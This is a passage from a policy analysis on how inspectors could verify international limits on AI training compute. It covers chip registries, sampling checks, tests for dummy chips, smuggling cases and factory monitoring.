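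The rule does not apply to chips in data centres inside the United States, because they have not left the country. The licence requirement also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or a social media user sees next. A customer who wants to train something else therefore has a reason to describe the job as a recommender, and whoever checks the claim needs to know what the chips did.

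The threshold does not depend on how long the chips are rented, so an operator could rent 750 H100s to a Chinese company around the clock for a year without reaching it. The customer would get about 274,000 chip-days, more than the whole example site supplies in a weekend. A customer could also spread its work over several such rentals. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share work over a network, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator has to combine the access of separate restricted customers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, had described the general problem nine months earlier. Members of the memo's working group thought that if a customer could split a sensitive job over about ten clusters, monitoring thresholds might have to be ten times lower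 than the size of run officials wanted to control. Cloud companies might then have to compare the behaviour of many accounts, most of which belong to researchers and ordinary firms.

A rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The bureau now holds that this rule already covered data centres that mainly served such companies from abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier deals contestable. Nvidia has told buyers that it will no longer sell to those who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

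Congress may settle part of the argument with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access itself as well as exports and transfers of goods. The House passed the act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it still had not become law in early December, when The Standard reported in *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

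Rented chip-hours may in one respect be easier to track than hours an operator uses itself. Tang and Tran note that cloud companies already meter their customers' use for billing and can in principle cut off access at once. An operator that diverts hours to its own secret project has no customer to bill. But metering records how much a customer used, not who the end user is, and some Chinese users have reportedly hidden behind intermediaries.

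Tang and Tran also warn that the two kinds of diversion can replace each other. If cloud access becomes harder to get, firms that would have rented may try to obtain chips, including by smuggling. Demand for rented hours may likewise fall if chips become easier to buy. A Verifier who sees a drop in one kind of diversion but cannot see the other therefore has only weak evidence of compliance.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

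Chips can be counted one by one, so a data centre resembles what nuclear inspectors call an item facility, where the records and a full count should match exactly. Stealing chips slowly is therefore a much weaker strategy than slowly stealing plutonium from a reprocessing plant, where measurement error can hide the missing grams. If 417 chips are removed each month, the operator has to explain each missing chip. The nuclear comparison is less helpful for detecting dummy chips, because a real chip that is switched off gives no sign comparable to the radiation that distinguishes a real fuel assembly from a dummy.

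Skimming chip-hours partly resembles the slow loss of nuclear material. An inspector can compare the total hours available, which is chips multiplied by time, with the hours attributed to declared jobs, idle time and repairs. The difference corresponds to material unaccounted for, and a small skim can go undetected within it. But no material leaves the site, and in that respect skimming is closer to the misuse of a declared reactor. The IAEA's 1956 Statute already allowed for more than material accounting, since it lets the agency apply safeguards to services, equipment, facilities and information, so that nobody uses what the agency supplies to further a military purpose.

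Seals and cameras would reveal the removal of chips, as they do for nuclear material, but they do little against a skim of chip-hours, because a model trained in secret can leave through the site's ordinary network cable. Inspectors therefore need their own estimate of how much work the site could have done, as they do at an enrichment plant whose operator may understate its capacity.

Unused chip-hours can't be stored. A state under a limit on chip-hours therefore can't quietly build up a reserve by running below the limit for a year, as it could with plutonium, unless the agreement lets it carry hours forward. This also makes inspection harder. Staff at a plutonium plant who find a shortfall can flush the vessels and measure again, but nobody can recount last month's chip-hours. Sensors or logs have to record use while the chips are running, because a gap in the measurements can't be filled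 later.

The model trained in those hours does last. Training software regularly saves the model's state, so an operator can stop on Sunday night and continue on another weekend months later. A limit therefore has to apply to the total hours over all the episodes. Once the run is complete, the operator can copy the weights anywhere. Inspectors who delete a set of weights know only that one copy is gone, whereas seizing 8 kg of hidden plutonium ensures that the state no longer has that material. Late discovery of a skim still stops further work and may lead to penalties, but it can't take back the finished model, so a check on hours is most useful while the forbidden run is unfinished.

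A stolen chip, by contrast, keeps supplying chip-hours until it breaks or becomes outdated. If the 5,000 missing chips last four years, they supply 7.3 million chip-days, more than 36 times as many as the seized weekend. Inspectors who recover them after one year prevent three-quarters of that use, but they do not prevent the use of any model the chips have already trained. Late discovery is therefore more useful for stolen chips than for stolen hours, and it makes sense to keep looking for chips that went missing long ago.

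A chip that one operator scraps as outdated can still be worth a great deal to another. Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026 that US data centres were retiring their H200s, while new US licences could let Chinese buyers acquire almost a million of them, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year. This demand gives owners a reason to falsely write off working chips, and an agreement that lets them remove chips from the inventory on retirement would make that easy. It would be safer to keep each chip in the inventory until an inspector has seen it destroyed.

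## How much diverted compute matters, and how fast it must be found

The IAEA can set its significant quantity for plutonium at 8 kg because physicists know roughly how much metal a bomb needs. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. Shavit wrote in 2023 that researchers could not yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the scale of its training, and he left the choice of limits to later work. The parties to a compute agreement would still have to negotiate a threshold quantity, the amount of diverted compute that the agreement's checks are designed to detect.

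Legislators in the United States have already chosen a compute threshold for another purpose. California defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA's copy of the enacted law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's bill text uses the same figure, and that law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also use 10^26, but its sponsors were still rewriting it in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

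The three state laws determine which developers have to publish safety plans and report incidents, and in Illinois also hire an independent auditor every year. None of them caps training. A treaty might well use a different figure, but 10^26 has the most legal backing so far.

### From operations to chips

At 40% utilisation an H100 does 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

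The example site supplies 36.5 million chip-days a year, and the run would use 7.9% of them. The same work would occupy 7,900 chips for a year, 32,000 chips for 90 days, or the whole site for 29 days.

The operator can divert this amount by removing 7,900 chips and running them elsewhere for a year, or by leaving every chip in its rack and diverting 7.9% of the chip-hours. It can also combine the two, so the threshold has to apply to their total.

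The smaller diversions at the example site look less alarming when compared with a training run of 10^26 operations. The 5,000 missing chips would need about 19 months to finish such a run, and a 2% skim would need four years. A seized weekend would supply only 7% of the compute, so the operator would need about fifteen such weekends.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed 40% utilisation. Shavit assumes, to be cautious, that a cheat gets the full peak speed out of every chip, which would cut the run to 1.2 million chip-days. The notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so this also comes to about 1.2 million chip-days, or 3.2% of the example site's yearly chip-days.

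The California and New York definitions count "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning precision, so a developer who trains in 8-bit reaches the threshold with fewer chip-hours. To account for precision, *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. A Verifier planning for a skilled cheat should use the lower chip-day figure, because the cheat would need to divert only that much.

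The threshold also has to apply to a whole state rather than to each site. A government with ten sites like the example could take 0.8% from each. Shavit notes that a government could likewise make several companies each contribute a few chips to one run. He proposes treating all the owners as a single Prover and sampling from their combined stock, which takes many more inspections.

### The price of a lower threshold

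The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It is far stricter than the state laws. It would put training runs under oversight from 10^22 FLOP and prohibit them above 10^24. At 40% utilisation, the amounts look like this at the example site:

| Run | Chip-days | Chips needed for a year | Share of the site's year | Time on the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 28,900 | 79 | 0.08% | 7 hours |
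| 10^25 FLOP | 289,000 | 790 | 0.8% | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 7,900 | 7.9% | 29 days |

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine to have a 90% chance of catching a training run above a compute threshold within 30 days of its end. An owner of 100,000 chips would have 60 examined a year if the threshold is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 771 if it is about 10^25, and nearly 3,000 if it is 2.6 × 10^24. The number is inversely proportional to the threshold. His method requires chips that save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, a feature chipmakers would have to build in or add through new firmware.

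He estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. This assumes that there are ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would take roughly ten times as many inspectors.

Untracked chips limit how low the detection threshold can usefully be set. Shavit points out that manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments may be unable to locate some of them. Every 1,000 untracked H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year. If a state might have that many, finding no diversion of 10^24 FLOP at the declared sites is weak evidence that the state has not done a run of that size.

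### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the requirement falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 could be trained with about 1,000 two years later. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, which is 0.9% of a year's compute at the example site.

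The threefold figure is an estimate from 2024, and an agreement should not rely on it for long. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, reaching the same ability after two years would take 2% of the site's annual compute. If it fell fivefold each year, that share would be 0.3%. Scher and Thiergart expected the requirement to fall faster if AI took over some of the research.

A thief needs fewer chips for the same run if the chips are newer. A B300 is about 3.4 times as fast as an H100, so some 2,300 of them could do the 10^26-operation run in a year. An agreement that sets its threshold in H100-equivalents doesn't have to be rewritten for each new chip. Newer chips are still easier to hide, because they do more work per watt. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, work per watt was improving by about 1.6 times a year.

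Whether the threshold should fall over time depends on what the parties fear. If they fear a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less compute to develop. If they mainly want to know who is building the most capable models, it may have to rise. Scher and Thiergart note that developers with the most compute tend to stay ahead, because they benefit from better algorithms too. California's approach fits the second aim. By January 2027 and every year after, a state department has to recommend whether to update the definition so that it still applies to models at the frontier. The department also has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model meets the definition, which would matter even more between rival states.

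After the long initial run, called pre-training, developers train a model further by fine-tuning it on extra examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software rewards good results. A threshold that covered only pre-training would leave out this later training. The California and New York laws count it, and so does the draft treaty's definition of a training run.

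The threshold quantity has to be well below the cap on a run, unless the parties can keep cheats from getting existing models. A cheat can continue training an existing model instead of starting from nothing. Suppose the parties cap runs at 10^26 FLOP, including any earlier training of the same model, and approve a model that took 9 × 10^25. The operator can secretly train it further and break the cap with just over 10^25 FLOP, or 0.8% of the site's annual compute. Checks that look only for diversions of 10^26 FLOP would be eight to ten times too coarse to catch this.

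Inference falls outside all these definitions. Scher and Thiergart expect the main risk to come at times from running models that already exist, and a small model can run on a laptop. Baker and colleagues doubt that a frontier model must run at large scale to be dangerous. An agreement could partly address this by setting the threshold as an amount of unexplained chip-time, whatever the chips were doing. It would then cover a secret inference service that used 2.9 million chip-days, but a small one would still go unnoticed.

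### The line at 16 chips

A different threshold, which the draft treaty sets at 16 H100-equivalents, determines which chips the inventory covers. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared, monitored facility, although its owner could still use it remotely. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by fast connections, or work together on a job over a network. Three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold.

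If Anyone Builds It derives its line of 16 H100s from its limits on training. On its assumptions, these chips take 7.3 days to do 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires oversight, and two years to do 10^24, the prohibited level. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore reach the first level but would find it impractical to reach the second. The chips cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few private individuals would be affected. According to the website, the line is twice the limit its book described as clearly safe, and may have to drop to eight chips.

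One critic, in an online discussion of the draft, thought a threshold of 16 chips was a bit too low. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 16 H100s at 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision would take almost 2,000 years to match. The critic assumed a tenfold improvement in algorithms and accepted a threshold at which matching those runs would take 50 years, which works out to about 64 chips. The proposal's defenders replied that their limit is 10^24 FLOP, not the size of today's largest runs, and that 8-bit training doubles the speed.

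The disagreement is mostly about the cap on training. On the website's assumptions, 64 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, so a 64-chip threshold is too loose for the draft's cap. The same chips would need 50 years to reach 10^26, so the threshold would be stricter than necessary if a treaty capped runs there. The weak point in the critic's calculation is its allowance for better algorithms. At a threefold improvement each year, a tenfold gain takes about two years. The draft would also ban much AI research, which should slow the improvement, but only if the ban works.

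The choice between a limit of 16 chips and one of 64 may matter less for inspectors than either side suggests, because data centres of either size would probably be hard to find. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but it is unclear how hard it would be to find those with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 would probably be difficult.

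Small clusters could also be pooled. About 500 clusters of 16 H100s could together do a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. Under the draft, connecting them would make them a single covered cluster, but someone would have to discover the connection first. Scher and Thiergart worry more about medium-sized sites, such as twenty with 5,000 chips each. They expect that a state could afford to split a run across such sites, even if this made it 30% more expensive.

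### Time between diversion and a finished run

Whoever steals chips must move them, find a building with enough power and cooling, and connect them to each other before using them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, similar to the demand of 5,500 American homes. At the same rate, 7,900 chips need about 9.5 MW and 32,000 need 39 MW. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW, and they think a state could feasibly hide a site of 5,000 chips.

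We can only guess how long all this takes. The IAEA's conversion times for metal can be checked against at least one historical case, the wartime work at Los Alamos. There is no comparable record of a state secretly moving thousands of AI chips and putting them to work. According to If Anyone Builds It, even openly gathering chips into declared sites could be slow, because the receiving sites might have to build more capacity first. A cheater who prepared a building in advance would avoid that delay.

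If inspectors assume such preparation, as the IAEA does in its estimates, only transport and installation are left, and it is safest to plan for a delay close to zero.

Skimmed hours need no such preparation, since the chips are already powered and networked. What remains in both cases is the time the computation takes, which follows from the speed of the chips:

| What the operator takes | Delay before use | Time to half of 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
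|---|---|---|---|
| 7,900 chips | Unknown | 6 months | 1 year |
| 32,000 chips | Unknown | 45 days | 90 days |
| 7.9% of the site's hours | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| All of the site's hours | None | 14 days | 29 days |

The last two columns are calculated, and their main uncertainty is utilisation. With 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, every time listed would be about 60% shorter, and the whole site would finish in 12 days.

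The halfway point matters because a Verifier wants to find the run before it finishes. Shavit's method can prove a violation only from snapshots taken after a run has passed the limit, so it reliably catches only runs of about twice the limit. He suggests that a Verifier who wants to act earlier should aim the checks at a fraction of the limit. Half is an arbitrary choice, but it leaves the parties some time to react. Nobody knows how much time they would need.

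For the stock ledger, the gain from a theft is at most the number of missing chips multiplied by the days between checks. To keep this below 1.45 million chip-days, which is half the threshold, an annual count must detect a loss of 4,000 chips. A quarterly check only needs to detect a loss of 16,000, and a monthly check 48,000. Frequent checks can therefore be crude, so a camera or a walk through the halls might be enough to show that a third of the racks are empty. A careful annual count would catch smaller thefts.

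These intervals would be less demanding if there were evidence of a delay before stolen chips could be used. If someone could show that a covert move takes at least 60 days, chips stolen just after a quarterly check would have run for at most 30 days by the next one, and the check could miss three times as many chips for the same number of diverted chip-hours. Without such evidence, it would be unwise to count on this delay.

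The flow ledger needs to be checked more quickly. An operator that turns the whole site over to secret work reaches the halfway point in two weeks, or in six days with efficient 8-bit training. A monthly review could happen after the run had finished. A weekly review would usually be in time for a threshold of 10^26, though a site with paying customers probably couldn't stop serving them for a week without complaints. The whole site needs less than three days for 10^25 and only hours for 10^24, so the checks would have to raise an alarm automatically.

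An operator that diverts 4% of a site's chip-hours for two years gets enough for the run while staying at about half the threshold in each annual account. The Verifier therefore has to carry unexplained hours forward from year to year and add them to those from the state's other sites. Whether inspectors could distinguish a 7.9% diversion from measurement error is a separate question, and a smaller diversion would be harder to detect.

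This problem is smaller for random inspections of individual chips. In Shavit's scheme, an operator who spreads a run over more time can use fewer chips, but inspectors then have more opportunities to examine each one. He calculates that spreading out the run raises the operator's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

The first declaration also has to happen quickly because, until the initial count, a state can hide chips without creating a gap in any record. If Anyone Builds It describes a staged start in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are declared and centralised within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would let inspectors start with the largest sites, but the website acknowledges that it also gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

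## Finding missing chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still shipped large numbers there. These smuggling cases are the best evidence of how chips go missing and how the people responsible try to hide it. They differ from breaches of an agreement in that nobody was comparing the chips with a declared inventory, and the people charged in the largest case are a server maker's staff and a broker rather than governments.

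### Chips smuggled to China

Smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The central estimate is more than six times the capacity of the example site, about a third of China's total and about 3% of the world's.

Its researchers estimated the number in two ways. First, they added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. Then they scaled it up, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, and got a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200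 to 12,000. After allowing for buyers who import without a dealer, they got 700,000. The published estimate combines the two results.

Both results rest on guesses. Nobody has measured what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch AI based its central value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range for that share is 10% to 80%, which alone could change the total eightfold. An earlier estimate of 452,000 falls within Epoch AI's range for the total, but both estimates draw on the same 2024 model, so their agreement adds little evidence. The figure of 282,000 from public allegations is firmer, though courts have yet to rule on most of those allegations.

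CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, attributes part of the uncertainty to a shortage of resources at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Even after the bureau took on the new chip controls in 2022, its enforcement budget fell in real terms.

Inspectors might face schemes like the one alleged in the largest prosecution. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. It then had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes for delivery to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there in a few weeks in April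 and May 2025.

The manufacturer's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working copies of the real ones. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Liaw had pleaded not guilty.

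Other cases are much smaller. In one, prosecutors told the court that 400 Nvidia A100s, an older model, had reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Fortune reports that officers stopped two more shipments in the same case, one containing ten supercomputers with H100s and the other containing 50 H200s. A separate group allegedly tried to route servers to China through a company in Thailand. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says that these buyers failed its checks and received no chips from it. That is some evidence that sellers' checks work, but such a statement doesn't cover buyers who pass them with good forgeries.

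A government that diverted its own chips would have an easier time than these smugglers, because it controls the customs officers and police who might stop it. But an agreement would give inspectors a list of chips to check and the right to see them.

### A registry and its receipts

The registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Shavit would start it at the factory, which makes many chips on one silicon disc, called a wafer. Other plants then cut up the wafer and package the chips. Each firm would record what it received and what it passed on, and the last recorded holder would have to account for any missing batch. Each chip would then be registered to its final owner, who would report any resale or loss.

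With these records, the nuclear accounting formula should balance exactly for chips. A similar comparison has already exposed a gap at Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's equipment listed only about 86,000. The difference of 50,000 chips, mostly newer models, is equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, more than the whole example site.

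The gap doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chips, since some could have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. C4ADS (2026), a US research group, reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. C4ADS traced diverted chips through six months of government records and concludes that its findings almost certainly understate the total. With a registry, investigators would have the serial numbers of the missing 50,000 chips and could ask the company to show them the chips.

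Receipts reveal that chips were removed when the buyer or the seller is honest, but they are less reliable when the two collude. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the buyer and some of the seller's staff produced false documents that matched each other.

Records from parties with no reason to coordinate are harder to fake. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as two customs offices classifying the same goods differently, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish how many chips are missing.

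Under an agreement, a state that sells chips to a rival would have a strong reason to report their serial numbers, so the buyer could not leave those chips out of its declaration undetected. This check is missing when a state makes its own chips.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that governments could set up a chip registry within a year. They knew of no central tracking of chips at the time. The parts of a registry that exist today are sales records, export licences and customs data, which different firms and governments hold separately.

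### How many chips to check

A registry is only as good as the checks on it. An inspector doesn't have to see every chip to find a large theft. If *m* chips are missing from a list of *N*, and the inspector makes *n* random checks, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − m/N)^n

At the example site, a thief needs about 7,900 chips to do a run of 10^26 operations in a year. Each random check then has a 92.1% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that 28 checks all do so is 0.921^28, or just under 10%, so 28 checks have a 90% chance of finding the theft.

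| Chips missing out of 100,000 | What they could compute in a year | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7,900 | 10^26 FLOP | 28 |
| 5,000 | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 45 |
| 790 | 10^25 FLOP | 291 |
| 79 | 10^24 FLOP | about 2,900 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If a state has ten such sites and takes 790 chips from each, 7,900 of a million chips are missing, and inspectors need 291 checks in total across all ten sites. Shavit's estimates for catching secret training runs use the same formula, with extra terms for how often chips save snapshots and how often inspectors visit.

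Frequent inspections can be very small. At the example site, a monthly inspection only has to detect a loss of 48,000 chips, and it needs four random checks for a 90% chance of doing so. For the same chance, a quarterly inspection needs 14 checks to detect a loss of 16,000 chips, and an annual one needs 57 to detect a loss of 4,000. All three schedules come to between 48 and 57 checks a year.

The formula assumes that the inspector picks serial numbers from the registry and asks to see those chips. Picking chips at random from the racks wouldn't reveal missing ones, because the inspector could only pick chips that are there. The formula also assumes that the operator doesn't learn the numbers in advance, since it could then bring back any missing chips on the list.

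Checks will also turn up honest mistakes. Suppose half a percent of the registry's entries are wrong because technicians moved chips to another hall and forgot to record the move. Then 28 checks would hit at least one wrong entry about 13% of the time. When a chip is missing, the operator should therefore have a short, fixed time to find it before anyone alleges theft.

A full count is also practical. If the example site keeps its chips in servers of eight, it has 12,500 servers. An inspector who takes one minute to scan each server's label would finish in about 26 working days, and a team of five would finish in just over five. A full count can reveal the loss of a single chip, whereas 28 random checks would have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of finding it.

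Scanning labels is quick because it tests very little. A proper examination includes reading each chip's logs and looking for tampering. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, a hundred inspectors would need a year to examine the whole example site.

### Telling a chip from a dummy

Inspectors who only counted labels would have missed the dummy servers in the US case, because the labels were real. The formula works for dummies only if inspectors recognise every one they check. If they recognise half, they need 58 checks instead of 28, and if they recognise none, no number of checks is enough.

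The easiest test is to switch the server on, which would expose a non-working copy. Shavit next suggests comparing the serial number on the outside with the one manufacturers often burn into the chip, which an inspector can read electronically.

An operator could program a cheap computer to report the right number, so the best test uses a secret that only the real chip holds. Some chips, including the H100, contain a private key, a long secret number they use to compute digital signatures. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key published by the manufacturer. The inspector should first unplug the server from the network, or the server could forward the random number to the real chip in another building and pass the signature back.

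This test proves that the key is present, but a state with unlimited physical access to its chips might extract a key and put it in a fake. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand such an attack. Shavit points out that most hardware attacks leave physical damage, which a close examination should find. If the operator doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data center, it could remove the storage drives and send the selected servers to a neutral site for examination.

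The timed test computation that would catch a falsely graded chip would also expose a weak chip, even if that chip held a stolen key.

These tests take much longer than scanning a label, but inspectors don't need to run them on every server. They can scan all 100,000 chips to check that none are missing, then test 28 of them. An operator that had replaced 7,900 chips with dummies would pass the scan but have a 90% chance of failing the tests.

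Manufacturers already visit some customers to inspect their equipment, as the Supermicro audit and Nvidia's Megaspeed catalogue show. No international inspectorate does this. Counts and identity tests both catch removal and substitution, but they don't catch a chip falsely written off, because the operator has taken it off the list the inspector picks from.

### Seals, cameras and location checks

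A count is true on the day of the count. Seals and cameras extend it to the weeks in between.

An inspector who has verified a server can put a seal on its case that visibly breaks if anyone opens it. At the next visit, an intact seal on a server in its recorded place means nobody has swapped the chips inside, and the inspector can skip the slower tests. Cameras can record servers leaving or arriving. Data centres already have them for security, but Scher and Thiergart expect international inspectors would install their own. Baker and colleagues suggest making the cameras tamper-evident, as nuclear inspectors do.

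Inspectors could also use portal monitoring, in which all equipment entering or leaving a site passes through a few doors that both sides watch. Scher and Thiergart cite START, the US–Soviet treaty on reducing nuclear weapons, as a precedent, and think data centres could have such portals within two years.

Portals help inspectors catch working chips that an operator falsely writes off as broken. Suppose 4% of the example site's chips fail beyond repair each year, but the operator reports 6%. The operator gains 2,000 unlisted working chips a year, and after four years it has enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations within a year. If every scrapped chip has to leave through a watched door, inspectors can test it there or follow it to the shredder.

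A state could avoid the cameras by keeping chips in hidden rooms. To find such rooms, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans, including during construction. They treat both cameras and design checks as supplements, because a determined state could probably get around either one.

Location checks would help find missing chips from a distance. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send a chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 km of the server. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

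Real networks add delays, so the location estimate is coarse. It could show that a chip hasn't been moved to a distant country, which would have been useful against the smugglers, but it could not detect a move from the declared hall to a warehouse across town. An unplugged chip sends no reply, and the operator can report it as broken until an inspector asks to see it. Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can leave a cheap computer at the declared site to answer in its place.

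In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that location checks were two to four years away, which means late 2026 to late 2028. They thought it might be faster for inspectors to fit a small, separate secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They allowed one or two years to develop this device and another year to produce it in bulk and fit it to existing chips, which someone would first have to find.

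### Watching the factories

Every tool described so far starts from a registered chip. An inspector can check all 100,000 entries for the example site, test every chip and find nothing wrong, while the operator runs another 20,000 chips that went straight from a factory to a secret building. No count can find those chips, because they have no registry entries. The only remedies are to register every chip when it is made or to find the secret building.

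Factories are the easier place to look. When Shavit wrote in 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, which efficient training chips need. He thinks other countries could detect a new plant by monitoring the trade in lithography equipment, the machines that print patterns on silicon. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, could prevent secret production for years. Factories have also made 14-nanometre chips with older machines, so those would need tracking too.

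At each plant, inspectors would combine cameras on key machines with audits of stock and interviews with staff. Scrap is probably the hard part, because many chips on a wafer don't work, and the share that do, called the yield, varies. If a factory prints a million AI chips a year and reports that 20% are defective when the true figure is 19%, 10,000 working chips go unregistered, more than the 7,900 in the example theft. This is the same trick as overstating the plutonium in waste, and similarly, inspectors have to count the chips on every wafer and see the rejects destroyed.

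Suppliers ship so many chips that even a small unregistered share matters. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If 0.4% of those chips went unregistered, they would be enough for the example run.

Factories track their wafers and customers track their orders, but no international body verifies either record. For production monitoring to work, each country with a factory would have to admit inspectors, and the state under suspicion may own the factory being inspected.

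Baker and colleagues describe a second defence against unregistered chips. A server could contain a lock that stops it from working unless its owner regularly renews its licence, which the authority would issue only for declared servers. A diverted server would stop working when its licence expired, wherever it was. The lock would have to survive attacks by a state with full access to the hardware, and no manufacturer has yet built one that rival states would trust.

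### Searching for hidden sites

Governments can also look for the data centres that house the chips. Satellite images can show a data centre under construction, and infrared images can show its heat. Electricity records may reveal a large new load. Suppliers of cooling systems, transformers and other specialised parts have records of who bought them. Intelligence agencies already use all of these methods, none of which requires permission from the suspected state. They are the only tools in this section that can find chips missed by both the registry and the factory monitors.

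Satellite images can't show what is inside a building. Scher and Thiergart doubt that analysts could tell a data centre with AI chips from one without, or reliably tell a data centre from other industrial buildings, except perhaps by its cooling equipment. A state can hide that equipment, or put the whole site underground or under water. Baker and colleagues note that hiding a site can also add to the risk of discovery. For instance, few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so a state that hired one would add to the number of people who could report it.

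Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should mainly track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Small clusters are hard to find, and operators are getting better at training one model across several of them. The world also has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips. Requiring states to open all the large ones would expose sites that run classified government networks, and inspectors would still have to look for AI chips inside, whereas only a handful of factories make the chips.

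The first argument is strong for a theft the size of the example, because 7,900 chips need only about as much power as an ordinary mid-sized data centre. It fails for very large sites, and Scher and Thiergart accept that a search might work if the parties only cared about sites with more than 50,000 chips. The second argument has probably weakened, because it relies on a 2024 estimate that AI used less than a fifth of data-centre power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since then. The third argument depends on access to the factories. Scher and Thiergart want both methods but consider chip tracking more reliable.

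Searches also make theft slower and more expensive even when they fail to find anything. A state that has to bury its building, disguise its power supply and limit its staff to people it trusts will take longer to start its run.

### Chips sold before the registry starts

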